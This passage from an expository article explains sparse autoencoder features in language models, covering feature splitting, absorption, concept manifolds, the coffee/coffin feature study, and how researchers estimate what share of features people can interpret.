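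$$H(Y \mid F) = P(F{=}1)\,H(Y \mid F{=}1) + P(F{=}0)\,H(Y \mid F{=}0)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, in bits. Without the feature, the loss would be $H(Y)$, so the feature saves $H(Y) - H(Y \mid F)$. This saving depends on how often the feature fires and on which tokens come next when it does and when it doesn't. It does not depend on whether the contexts in which it fires have anything else in common.

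Suppose a text contains four equally common kinds of context, which end in "Apollo", "pp.", "she" and "of the". The next token is a digit with probability 0.9 after each of the first two and 0.1 after each of the other two. The model only has to predict whether a digit comes next. Digits follow half the time overall, so without any feature the loss is 1 bit.

| The feature fires on | Loss when it fires | Loss when it does not | Average loss | Saving |
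|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Apollo" and "pp." | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| "Apollo" only | 0.47 bits | 0.95 bits | 0.83 bits | 0.17 bits |

The second feature is easy to name, but when it does not fire, the model cannot distinguish "pp." from "she" and "of the". The probability of a digit in that case is $(0.9+0.1+0.1)/3 \approx 0.37$, which leaves almost a full bit of uncertainty. The first feature groups a space programme with an abbreviation for page numbers, but it reduces uncertainty three times as much as the second.

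The grouping does not make the prediction worse here, because a digit is equally likely after both contexts. By contrast, the two-feature neuron in the example from Bricken and colleagues had to split its probability between two tokens.

Grouping helps most when the model has room for few features. Two separate features, one for "Apollo" and one for "pp.", would together save the same 0.53 bits as the grouped feature. They would save more if the model also had to predict which digit comes next. If the digit were always 1 after "Apollo" and always 2 after "pp.", a model with only the grouped feature would have to split its probability between 1 and 2. This adds one bit of loss whenever a digit follows these contexts, or 0.45 bits per token on average. A feature that distinguished the two contexts would remove that loss. The same objective can therefore reward both a grouping that nobody would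 make and the familiar distinction within it.

Theoretical work also suggests that features can follow token correlations instead of concepts. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), a study of how representations develop during next-token training, summarises research in which similar next-token probabilities cause the representations of different contexts to align.

### Opaque by its inputs, clear by its effect

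One could object that the grouped feature is understandable, because it means "a digit comes next". The contexts in which it fires look arbitrary, but its effect on the prediction is easy to describe.

Bricken and colleagues found features like this in their one-layer transformer, and they recommend interpreting every feature by both its inputs and its effect. One of their features fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical text, but also on words such as "special" and "this". All of these words can come before a noun, which makes sense because the feature raises the probability of nouns such as "denominator". Another feature fires on DNA sequences, but also on the punctuation in "5'-TCT" before the sequence begins. When the researchers turned this feature off, the model predicted the following DNA less well, so the feature's response to the punctuation was useful.

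A third feature is closer to a pure token correlation. It fires on single digits in base64, a way of writing data as random-looking strings of letters and digits, and makes the model more likely to predict that the next token is not a digit. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, would normally have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit standing alone is evidence that no digit follows. People who read base64 have no use for the category "digit that the tokenizer left on its own", but a few sentences are enough to explain both when the feature fires and what it does.

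A feature with a clear effect is not always interpretable. People can use the description "fires when a digit is likely" to predict when the invented feature fires only because they know that digits follow "pp.". If a model could predict digits in contexts where people could not, people would understand the feature's effect but would be unable to say when it fires, so it would meet only half of the standard for being interpretable.

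Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the input and output sides of each feature from the weights of the model and the SAE, without collecting example texts. They compared the direction that switches each feature on with the model's vectors for input tokens, and computed which output tokens the feature's own direction would make more likely. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, features in early layers mostly responded to groups of related input tokens, and features in late layers mostly promoted groups of related output tokens. The share of features that passed the output test rose from almost zero in the first layers to more than 50% in the last. The rise is more informative than the percentages, which depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median of one chosen layer.

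They checked the output side by ablation. Removing a feature that had passed the test changed the score of its main output token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features of similar strength that had failed. Describing a feature in a late layer only by the texts that activate it may therefore miss the part that is easiest to understand, which is its effect on the output.

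Other features have a clear role but no clear link to any token. In attention, the model compares a query from one position in the text with keys from that position and earlier ones, then takes the most information from the positions whose keys match best. Liu and Deng identified features that strongly affect the next layer's queries or keys. Removing the features that affect queries changed the attention pattern by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing comparable features. The ratio was 9 to 37 for features that affect keys. Understanding such a feature by its effect would require knowing what the attention accomplishes.

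These routing features may still correspond to human concepts. A feature passes Liu and Deng's test of meaning only if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, so a feature for irony would probably fail. Their results show that some useful features have no simple meaning in terms of tokens, but not whether those features have a more abstract one.

### The same word in many contexts

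Token-in-context features fire on a particular token in a particular kind of text. In one of their larger dictionaries of features, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred that respond mainly to the word "the". One fires on "the" in writing about machine learning and raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". Another fires on "the" in mathematical writing more generally and raises the probability of "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". Few people would think of "the, in machine learning" as a concept, but anyone who knows the word and the field can understand the combination.

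The distinction between contexts comes from the model rather than the SAE. An SAE is trained only on activations, so it gets no information about how later computation uses them. If a feature's effect on the output still fits the contexts in which it fires, the SAE cannot have created that match. Such distinctions would help the model predict the next token, since different nouns follow "the" in different subjects.

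The number of separate features is less certain. Small dictionaries tend to contain one feature for a token and another for a context, while larger ones contain features for combinations of the two. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a family of these features may form a two-dimensional structure, with token and context as its dimensions. The model might then need far fewer independent quantities than the SAE has entries.

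An SAE can also make a feature look more like a plain token detector than it is. Small dictionaries contained features that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. This was puzzling because the model can learn which tokens usually follow "P" without using its MLP neurons. A larger dictionary instead contained many "P" features, each for a different context and with a different effect on the output. The researchers concluded that the single "P" feature was a blurred average of these.

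### Splitting and absorption

The "P" features are an example of feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one feature with several more specific ones. When Bricken and colleagues increased the dictionary from 512 to 4,096 entries, one base64 feature became three. The original fired on all base64 text. Of the new features, one fired more on letters, and another was the single-digit feature described above. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it fired on those that encoded ordinary text. A dictionary with 16,384 entries had many more base64 features.

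The third base64 feature shows that splitting can uncover a real distinction that people had not thought to look for. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that an SAE can also lower its loss by splitting a feature when the model contains no finer distinction. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an SAE with a built-in hierarchy, gives the example of an SAE with one feature for commas and another for question marks but none for punctuation in general. The model may still represent the general concept even though the SAE's dictionary lacks it.

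Absorption leaves a general feature with exceptions that look arbitrary to a person. For example, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes how an SAE feature may fire on words that start with S but not on "short". A more specific feature fires on "short" instead and also carries the information about its first letter.

This lowers an SAE's sparsity penalty without making its reconstruction worse. Suppose the model stores "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 when the word is "short". An SAE with one entry for each direction reconstructs the activation exactly, with a sparsity penalty of $1+1=2$ (times $\lambda$). If the second entry instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation for "short" exactly by itself, with strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The first entry stays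 at zero, so the penalty falls to 1.41, or to 1 if the penalty counts active entries. The reconstruction and penalty for all other S words stay the same.

Absorption needs no extra entries here because every instance of "short" starts with S, so two entries are enough, one for "short" and one for all other S words. Two independent features can occur in three combinations (either one alone, or both), so absorption would require a third entry. Absorption therefore needs fewer entries for hierarchical features than for independent ones, and hierarchies are common in human concepts.

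Several recent theories link absorption to hierarchy among concepts. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that when concepts are hierarchical, SAE training can settle on solutions with absorption. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the specific categories is "none of the others". However, the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that one well-known result assumes features at right angles with equal strengths, and that the result does not establish that the best possible SAE would absorb. The review also cites measured absorption rates that average up to about 0.35 and rise with the size and sparsity of the dictionary.

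The opposite can happen too. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses the word absorption for cases in which "apple", "banana" and "pear" disappear into one shared "fruit" direction. Suppose that $k$ of these specific concepts are active at once, that each active SAE entry costs $\lambda$, and that each concept differs from the shared direction by a part of length $\alpha$. Replacing $k$ entries with one saves $(k-1)\lambda$. If the differing parts are at right angles, it adds a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared direction is therefore cheaper when

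$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Zhang gives this boundary, which lies at $\lambda = 0.5$ for two fruits and $\alpha = 0.5$. So whether an SAE has a feature for apples can depend on a penalty its designer chose.

The usual test for absorption supports the view that the gaps come from the SAE. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a word's first letter directly from the model's activations. They then look for words on which the probe succeeds but the main SAE feature for that letter fails. If another SAE feature fires on such a word and points in a direction similar to the probe's, they count it as absorption. The probe's success means that the model's activations contain the first letter of these words, in the same direction as for other words.

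*C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to the sparsity penalty, which treats each input separately, and adds a loss term that rewards consistent features across inputs. In its experiments, this reduces both problems without making reconstruction worse. Changing the SAE's loss doesn't change the language model, so a feature that disappears as a result was probably not a feature of the model. A feature for "starts with S, except *short*" is therefore weak evidence that useful features are hard to understand.

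### Correlated concepts

A method may also blend concepts that often occur together. For example, if most science articles in the collection it learns from have a positive tone, it may blend "science" with "positive".

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this by generating 382,884 training sentences, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They varied how strongly pairs of these concepts were correlated, and used the sentences to train SAEs and supervised probes on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, without retraining the models themselves.

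Probes matched the concepts better than SAEs. The probes and one SAE design stayed fairly stable up to a correlation of 0.5, but most methods, including the supervised ones, got worse above that. The SSAE, which learns from contrasts between examples, did not get worse until the correlation reached 1.

The models were the same in every condition, so the deterioration must come from the methods and their training data. A probe for each of the four concepts could read it accurately while doing no better than chance on the other three, so the models represented the concepts separately. A blended feature found by an SAE may therefore reflect a coincidence in the texts used to train the SAE. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether language models trained on correlated text blend concepts themselves.

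Most SAE features were sensitive to only one concept, so blending was not the main reason they matched the concepts poorly. But each concept was spread over many features, so someone looking at one feature would see only a fragment of "past tense" or "science". Adding SAE features to a probe kept improving its predictions of a concept until it had at least ten, after which the gains were small.

When Mueller and colleagues steered a model by changing a single feature, the change generally affected several concepts, even when the SAE had learned from data without correlations. They had chosen features by their influence on the output, because earlier work had found that the features that detect a concept often differ from those that control it. The features acted on separate parts of the activation space, so simple overlap between them does not explain the side effects. The cause may lie in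 how the model's later layers combine information. If so, a feature can fire on one recognisable concept and still have effects that the concept does not predict.

There is also evidence that models use correlations when they store features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to store which words occur in passages of internet text, using fewer dimensions than words. In earlier experiments with uncorrelated features, interference between overlapping directions was noise that the network had to filter out. With real word statistics, the networks placed words that occur together in similar directions, so the presence of one strengthened the reading of the other. This overlap helps the network, and an SAE that split it into separate words would hide part of how the network works.

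### Concepts on curves and surfaces

Some concepts can't be represented along a single direction. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, and a straight line can't place every day next to both the day before it and the day after it.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such structures in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sentences that differed mainly in one quantity and plotted the activations. Days formed a loop, and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around the bowl. Ages and temperatures also lay on smooth structures, with similar values close together. Mathematicians call such curves and surfaces manifolds, although Bhalla and colleagues use the word loosely.

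These structures are part of the model and affect its output. When researchers gradually moved the activation from its average for Wednesday to its average for Thursday, the probabilities of the corresponding outputs changed smoothly. Similar interventions changed how the model named colours and described temperatures.

Theory can now explain some of these shapes from word statistics. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, begin with simple word-embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of words $i$ and $j$ occurring together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, these models approximately learn from the table

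$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

In a table of word co-occurrence, the entry for two words is positive when they occur together more often than they would by chance. The word vectors follow the table's leading eigenvectors, which are its strongest patterns.

For the months, the entries depend almost entirely on how far apart two months are in the calendar. January and March are related in about the same way as June and August. The main patterns in any table with this symmetry are sine and cosine waves. Apart from a scale factor, the first two coordinates of month number $t$ are therefore

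$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{12},\; \sin\frac{2\pi t}{12}\right)$$

which places the twelve months evenly around a circle. Faster waves in further coordinates add ripples. Historical years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve with similar ripples. Karkada and colleagues found close matches to these predictions both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

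The circle persisted even after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Their explanation is that many other words also vary with the time of year, so each month's position can be recovered from how often it appears with them. In this case, token correlations lead to a concept that people already have, because the season causes the correlations.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) makes a similar claim for hierarchies of nouns. But pairwise statistics cannot be the whole explanation. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that such accounts describe a fixed arrangement of representations, usually in simple models, while a real language model transforms its representations from layer to layer. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language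 Models* (2025) tracked how models learned to connect words with descriptions of a scene. Early in training, models improved most on pairs that often occurred together. Later improvement depended less on how often the pairs co-occurred, which suggests that the models had learned something more complex.

SAEs tend to break curved structures into pieces. Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on Llama's activations and checked whether a small, fixed group of features could reconstruct each curve or surface. None succeeded. Each structure was spread over many overlapping features, most of which fired on only part of it. For historical years, most of the SAEs had some features that carried information about the decade and others that fired every ten years.

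A feature that fires on 1907, 1917 and 1927 is easy to describe, but few people have any use for the category. It is one of the pieces into which an SAE splits a familiar concept, the year. A feature for a small patch of the colour surface could be harder to name. This fragmentation comes from the SAE, because its loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction but not keeping the pieces of a structure together.

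The researchers partly reassembled the structures by grouping features according to which fired together and which excluded each other. Without using labels, they recovered the structures for temperature and colour and found an unexpected one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They consider the method unreliable because some features belong to more than one structure. Even so, people may easily recognise a concept in a group of features when they can't recognise it in any single member, and researchers who judge features one at a time would count every member as a failure.

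### The coffee feature that fires on coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tested whether the SAE results that Anthropic reported for Claude 3 Sonnet hold for another model. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers, with 32,768 features each. OpenAI's o4-mini had written a description of each feature from texts that activated it.

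The basic results held up. A feature in layer 18, described as "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee. Raising its activation made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Lowering it made the model describe a product imported from Brazil for Swedish breakfasts without mentioning coffee. More abstract features also worked, including one for regret and mourning and one for hypothetical phrases such as "would have".

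Other features did not match their descriptions. One in layer 29, which o4-mini had described as "references to coffee", fired on the token "coff" wherever it occurred, including in "coffin". When the researchers strongly suppressed this feature and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A "Morocco" feature fired on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". A feature supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fired on the word "exposure" in photography.

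Ronge and colleagues argue that features for character sequences undermine the claim that SAEs find human concepts. This is a fair criticism of the features' descriptions, but the "coff" feature itself is not hard to understand. Once someone corrects its description to "the letters *coff*", the description predicts both when the feature fires and what happens when it is suppressed. The feature is near the model's output, and Liu and Deng found that late features in the same model tend to promote particular output tokens. If this one promotes "coff", it could help the model write either word. Like the invented digit feature, it would group unrelated contexts because they have the same continuation.

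The researchers also found it hard to tell similar features apart. Layer 18 had five features whose descriptions mentioned coffee, including one for cafés and coffee culture and one for drinks, particularly wine and coffee. For each feature, the researchers chose ten terms that fitted its description better than the other four descriptions. If the descriptions were accurate, each feature should have responded to its own terms more strongly than the other features did, but only two of the five did so. Across all layers, more than 150 features had descriptions that mentioned coffee. Three had the same description, "references to coffee", but fired on different words and had different effects.

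Having several coffee features in one layer looks like feature splitting, so their number may be a result of the SAE. What distinguishes them is less clear. The feature described as being for wine and coffee fired on words after "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone. The description gave the usual topic of the texts instead of the phrases that made the feature fire.

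One feature whose description mentions climate change fired on more than 96% of all tokens, so the description is almost no help in predicting when it fires. Other features responded far more strongly to the marker that opens every text than to any word. Two of these, for money and for weight loss, could still steer the output towards the topics in their descriptions, though somewhat erratically. Ronge and colleagues do not establish whether these patterns come from Llama or from the SAEs.

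Steering was sensitive to the amount of change:

- When the researchers raised a tennis feature slightly, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer. Only a larger increase produced tennis.
- A feature for the health effects of coffee made the model choose coffee at a setting of 5. At 6 and 8, it chose tea first, and at 8 its grammar began to fail.
- A feature for pigeons and "airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin. It did not produce a pigeon at any of the three settings.

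Changes in early layers often made the output chaotic, while those in late layers had little effect. Bhalla and colleagues offer one explanation for this kind of fragility. If a feature covers only one patch of a curved structure, raising it can push the activation off the curve into a region that the model does not normally use.

These examples are suggestive, but each shows only one continuation. The model chose its words partly at random, and the researchers used the same random seed throughout. A small disturbance could therefore have changed baseball to soccer even if the tennis feature had no connection with soccer. Repeated samples would show whether the feature makes soccer more likely.

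Ronge and colleagues say they chose their examples to warn against generalising from successful demonstrations, and acknowledge that they could not examine a representative sample. A few easily found failures show that a plausible description of a feature cannot be trusted without testing, but not how common such failures are among the model's features.

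## How many features of language models people can interpret

To estimate what share of a model's features people can interpret, researchers have to draw features at random, score them all by the same rule, and set a threshold above which a feature counts as interpretable. Early work rarely did this. Barez and colleagues describe it as largely manual, with researchers inspecting single neurons and reporting what they found, such as neurons that tracked quotation marks or line lengths. One good example proves that interpretable features exist, but not how common they are.

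Researchers score features in two ways. In human rating, a person studies examples of a feature firing and grades how well a single explanation fits them. In automated interpretation, a language model writes a description of the feature, then uses only that description to predict where the feature fires in new text.

### One feature from its first examples to a score

Bricken and colleagues followed a few features of their one-layer transformer in detail. One of them seemed to fire on Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu share. They could check this without a human judge, because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, reserves blocks of numbers for each script. They wrote a rule that scores any string $s$ by how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole:

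$$\log\frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The share of Arabic among those tokens rises with how strongly the feature fires, from 25% when it is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

A feature could fire only on Arabic and still miss most Arabic text. In a random set of examples, this feature missed the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", in five places, and a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. To account for both missed Arabic and firing on other text, the researchers correlated the feature's activation with the rule's output over 40 million tokens. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none.

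They then removed the feature, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters and better only at predicting punctuation that other scripts also use. They also held the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, and the model wrote text that fitted the description.

The same correlation for three other features shows how much the score depends on the quality of the description:

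| Feature | Correlation with the rule |
|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.80 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 |
| Base64 | 0.38 |

The base64 feature comes last mainly because its rule is too broad and also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature in the dictionary. The DNA rule is too narrow, since it rejects sequences with spaces, such as "TGG AGT". In all but two of the sampled cases where the feature and the rule disagreed, the text was DNA, as the feature indicated. So a low score can mean that nobody has found the right description yet. Bricken and colleagues mention features that they understood only after a closer look.

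### Replacing the rule with a language model

Few features have a rule like this. Nobody can write a short program that recognises, say, text about fantasy games. For the rest of the dictionary, Bricken and colleagues adapted a procedure from earlier work at OpenAI:

1. They collected 49 short texts for each feature. Ten came from its strongest firings and 24 from weaker levels. Five were random, and ten contained the feature's favourite tokens in other contexts. They rounded all activations to whole numbers from 0 to 9.
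2. They gave the texts to Claude 2, Anthropic's language model at the time, along with the output tokens that the feature makes most and least likely and eight worked examples by people. Claude wrote a short description.
3. In a new session, Claude received the description and 60 unseen texts of nine tokens each, and predicted the feature's activation on all 540 tokens.
4. They compared the predictions with the real activations.

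The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which checks whether the predictions put the tokens in the right order. If $d$ is the difference between a token's true rank and its predicted rank, and there are $n$ tokens without ties, the score is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose five tokens have true activations of 0, 1, 4, 6 and 9, and the model predicts 1, 0, 3, 8 and 7. The predictions swap the order of the first two tokens and of the last two, so $\sum d^2 = 4$ and $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. All five predicted values are wrong, but they rank the tokens in roughly the right order.

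Twenty of the 60 test texts contain tokens the feature usually fires on, but in contexts where it doesn't fire. These texts reveal when a description leaves out the context a feature depends on. If a feature fires on "the" only in writing about machine learning, someone using the description "the word *the*" would wrongly predict that it fires on these texts too.

A second test covered the feature's effect on the output. Claude saw the same description and a list of tokens, half of which the feature promotes, and judged which ones could plausibly come next. It was right 74% of the time on average for SAE features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its predictions of activations were also clearly better for features than for neurons.

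These scores depend heavily on which texts are tested. Most SAE features in this dictionary fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 100,000, and its description wrongly predicts firing on one in 1,000. In a million tokens of ordinary text, the feature fires ten times and the description wrongly predicts firing about a thousand times, so at most 1% of its predictions of firing are correct. A test with only ten random texts would be unlikely to reveal this problem. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the texts to match how often each kind occurs, many features' scores fell close to zero, while those of neurons changed less. They had reasons to distrust the reweighted score, since a description can do well on it by predicting almost no firing. Still, a description that distinguishes Arabic from Hebrew on a balanced test may poorly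 predict when the feature fires across the whole internet.

### Human ratings in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any automatic measure. One of them rated 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons without being told which were features and which were neurons. For each one, he formed an interpretation from all the examples and then graded each range separately, from weak activation to strong. Grading the weaker ranges is important because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to someone who sees only their strongest examples.

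| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well it fits the tokens that fire in this range | 0–5 |
| How well it fits the output tokens that the feature promotes | 0–3 |
| Whether output tokens that don't fit have clearly weaker effects than those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because the fourth item applies only when the third falls short of full marks. The median neuron scored 0, which means the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median range of an SAE feature scored 12. The researchers felt, "very subjectively", that features scoring above 8 were quite interpretable, and at least half of the rated ranges met that standard.

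This is a large difference, but it is based on the judgments of one rater, who was also an author. Although the labels were hidden, an experienced rater could often have guessed whether he was looking at an SAE feature or a neuron, because in random text SAE features were inactive on 88% of tokens on average and neurons on 54%.

Before sampling, the researchers also set aside 168 of the 4,096 entries that never fired in 100 million examples and another 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million. Their informal impression was that almost none of the very rare features are interpretable and almost all of the others are. Taken at face value, this gives about 3,636 interpretable features, which is 89% of the dictionary or 93% of the entries that ever fired. The ratings support only the weaker claim of "at least half", and the true share for this small model probably lies between the two. The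 researchers do not think that their features are completely monosemantic, "nor are all of them necessarily cleanly interpretable".

The very rare features belong in the count only if they reflect something in the language model itself. Bricken and colleagues think they are artefacts of SAE training. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication Bricken and colleagues published with their study, was less sure. He trained an SAE on another one-layer model and found that more than half of its features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features responded to the same direction in the activations, and on one input 95% of them fired together. He could not work out what the direction meant. It appeared again with different random seeds, and he took this as a sign that it is a real part of the model. But when he trained an SAE to avoid that direction, a similar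 cluster formed around a new one, which looks more like an artefact of the SAE. If the original direction is a real part of the model, then an expert could not interpret a direction in a very simple language model, although he did not show that it lowers the model's prediction error.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer transformer learns little about the world, which may make its features easy to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published by Anthropic in May 2024, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. The researchers trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on the residual stream halfway through the model.

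They inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand. The neurons were much harder to interpret and typically fired in several unrelated contexts. They also ran the automated procedure on 100 of each, using the newer Claude 3 Opus both to write the explanations and to make the predictions, and the features scored higher on average. Both results show that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons, but they don't establish what percentage of features people can interpret. The average score can be higher even if a large minority of features remain opaque.

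More impressively, a single description can fit a feature's activity across languages and even in images. The researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Greek. In each example, no other feature had a higher average activation. The bridge feature also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. A feature that tracked a string of letters, like the "coff" feature in Llama, could not respond to the same concept in different scripts or in pictures.

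Another feature, for transit infrastructure, fires on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. To test what it does, the researchers fixed it at five times its highest normal value, and the model mentioned a bridge in an answer where it otherwise would not have. They had based the description only on texts where the feature fires, and it did not fire in this text before they intervened, so the description correctly predicted something new. However, the feature never reaches such a high value in normal use, and a single changed answer doesn't show how reliable the effect is.

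A feature for errors in code had a more thorough examination. It fired when a Python program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". The researchers then tried to break the obvious descriptions one at a time:

- It fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages, C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python.
- It did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general detector of typing errors.
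- It fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs, so it was not limited to misspelled code.

When the researchers increased the feature's activation on a correct program, the model produced a false error message. When they set the activation to a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the bug. "Error in code" therefore predicts both when this feature fires and what it does, and no list of tokens could replace that description. The researchers add that the feature probably doesn't cover every kind of error, and that other features may cover the rest.

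None of these features came from the random sample. The researchers chose the bridge and transit features because they were simple to describe, and found the code feature by looking for features that fire on programs. These examples show how closely a feature in a large model can match a human concept, but not how often features do.

### A description for every feature

SAEs have since grown so large that people can examine only a small fraction of their features by hand. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) reports that current SAEs often have hundreds of thousands to millions of features, citing the Claude study and OpenAI's work on scaling SAEs, which included GPT-4. Researchers have therefore used language models to interpret the features, as in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2024).

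To make a map for browsing features, Marcílio-Jr and Eler had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, describe all 36,864 SAE features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open language model. The map sorts the features by their descriptions but doesn't include a score for how well each description predicts when its feature fires.

Some of the descriptions show why a score is necessary. One feature supposedly responds to short labels, such as file extensions and the "M" in "M.V.P.", and also to the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". These triggers share no obvious concept, which would suit a polysemantic feature. Another description refers to tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The instructions to GPT-5-mini used these brackets to mark where the feature had fired, so the model seems to have described the researchers' annotations as if they were part of the text.

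The set-up made such errors likely. GPT-5-mini was given only the 16 texts that activated each feature most strongly, and polysemantic features are easiest to mistake for monosemantic ones in such texts. It also had to begin each answer with "This neuron captures", which left it no natural way to report finding no pattern. A fluent description is therefore weak evidence that a feature is interpretable. The proportion of features with a *good* description depends on the model and layer, the scoring method, the threshold and the features left out of the sample, so a percentage without these details means little.

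### What a share of features leaves out

Even an exact share would describe the dictionary, and the dictionary is an incomplete picture of the model. Large SAEs contain many dead entries, which never fire. In the Claude study, an entry counted as dead if it stayed silent on a sample of ten million tokens:

| Entries in the SAE | Dead | Still active (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
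| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

Leaving dead entries out of the count is fair, since they describe nothing in the model. But the share of interpretable features, if measured on the active features of the largest SAE, would apply to only about a third of its entries. Barez and colleagues also list duplicated features, and features that change with the SAE's random starting point, among the method's known failures. Duplicates can inflate the number of interpretable features without adding to what people understand. If the features change from one training run to the next, the share depends on the particular SAE as much as on the model.

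A more serious gap is that the SAE misses some features entirely. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs on request, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Rarer concepts were more likely to be missing. *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that a dictionary would need about a billion active features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The model can still combine other features to represent a concept that has no dedicated one. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City.

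The researchers searched for missing features by taking lists of boroughs, chemical elements, animals and foods and checking which ones had a feature. This method can find only missing human concepts, so it would overlook any rare features that match nothing people know. The missing boroughs are familiar concepts, but they therefore don't show that larger dictionaries would mostly add features people can name.

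Interpretations also fit weak activations less well, since the Claude features become less specific as they fire more weakly. For example, the transit feature fires weakly on instructions about which holes to use when assembling parts. The researchers suggest that activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. Alternatively, the SAE may have found a slightly wrong direction, other features may interfere, or the description may be slightly inaccurate. They also point out that strong activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that rounding weak ones down to zero can make features more specific without much loss in reconstruction. Each weak activation therefore matters less, though a feature may fire weakly far more often than strongly.

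Finally, some of the activation never enters the dictionary. The Claude SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so up to 35% had no features attached to it, interpretable or not. This figure is hard to read, because later layers may ignore some of that variation. For their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues measured the effect on prediction instead. They compared the model's loss in normal operation, $L$, with its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the MLP activations, $L_{\text{SAE}}$, and when they set those activations to zero, $L_0$:

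$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0 - L}$$

The dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn that these percentages make the SAE look better than it is, because setting a whole layer to zero damages a model so badly that almost any replacement looks good. They could reach similar figures by training a new transformer with a much smaller MLP. They also expect that recovering the last few per cent will take more and more features.

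They propose replacing the activations with the ones that people or language models would predict from the descriptions, then measuring how well the model still works. This would be a better test because it would account for bad descriptions, missing features and weak, unexplained firing all at once, and it would come closest to measuring how much of a model people understand. The obstacle was the cost, which they estimated in 2023 at $12,500 to $25,000 for simulating 100,000 features on one text of 4,096 tokens. A proper test needs many texts.

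### Representations that a model can put into words

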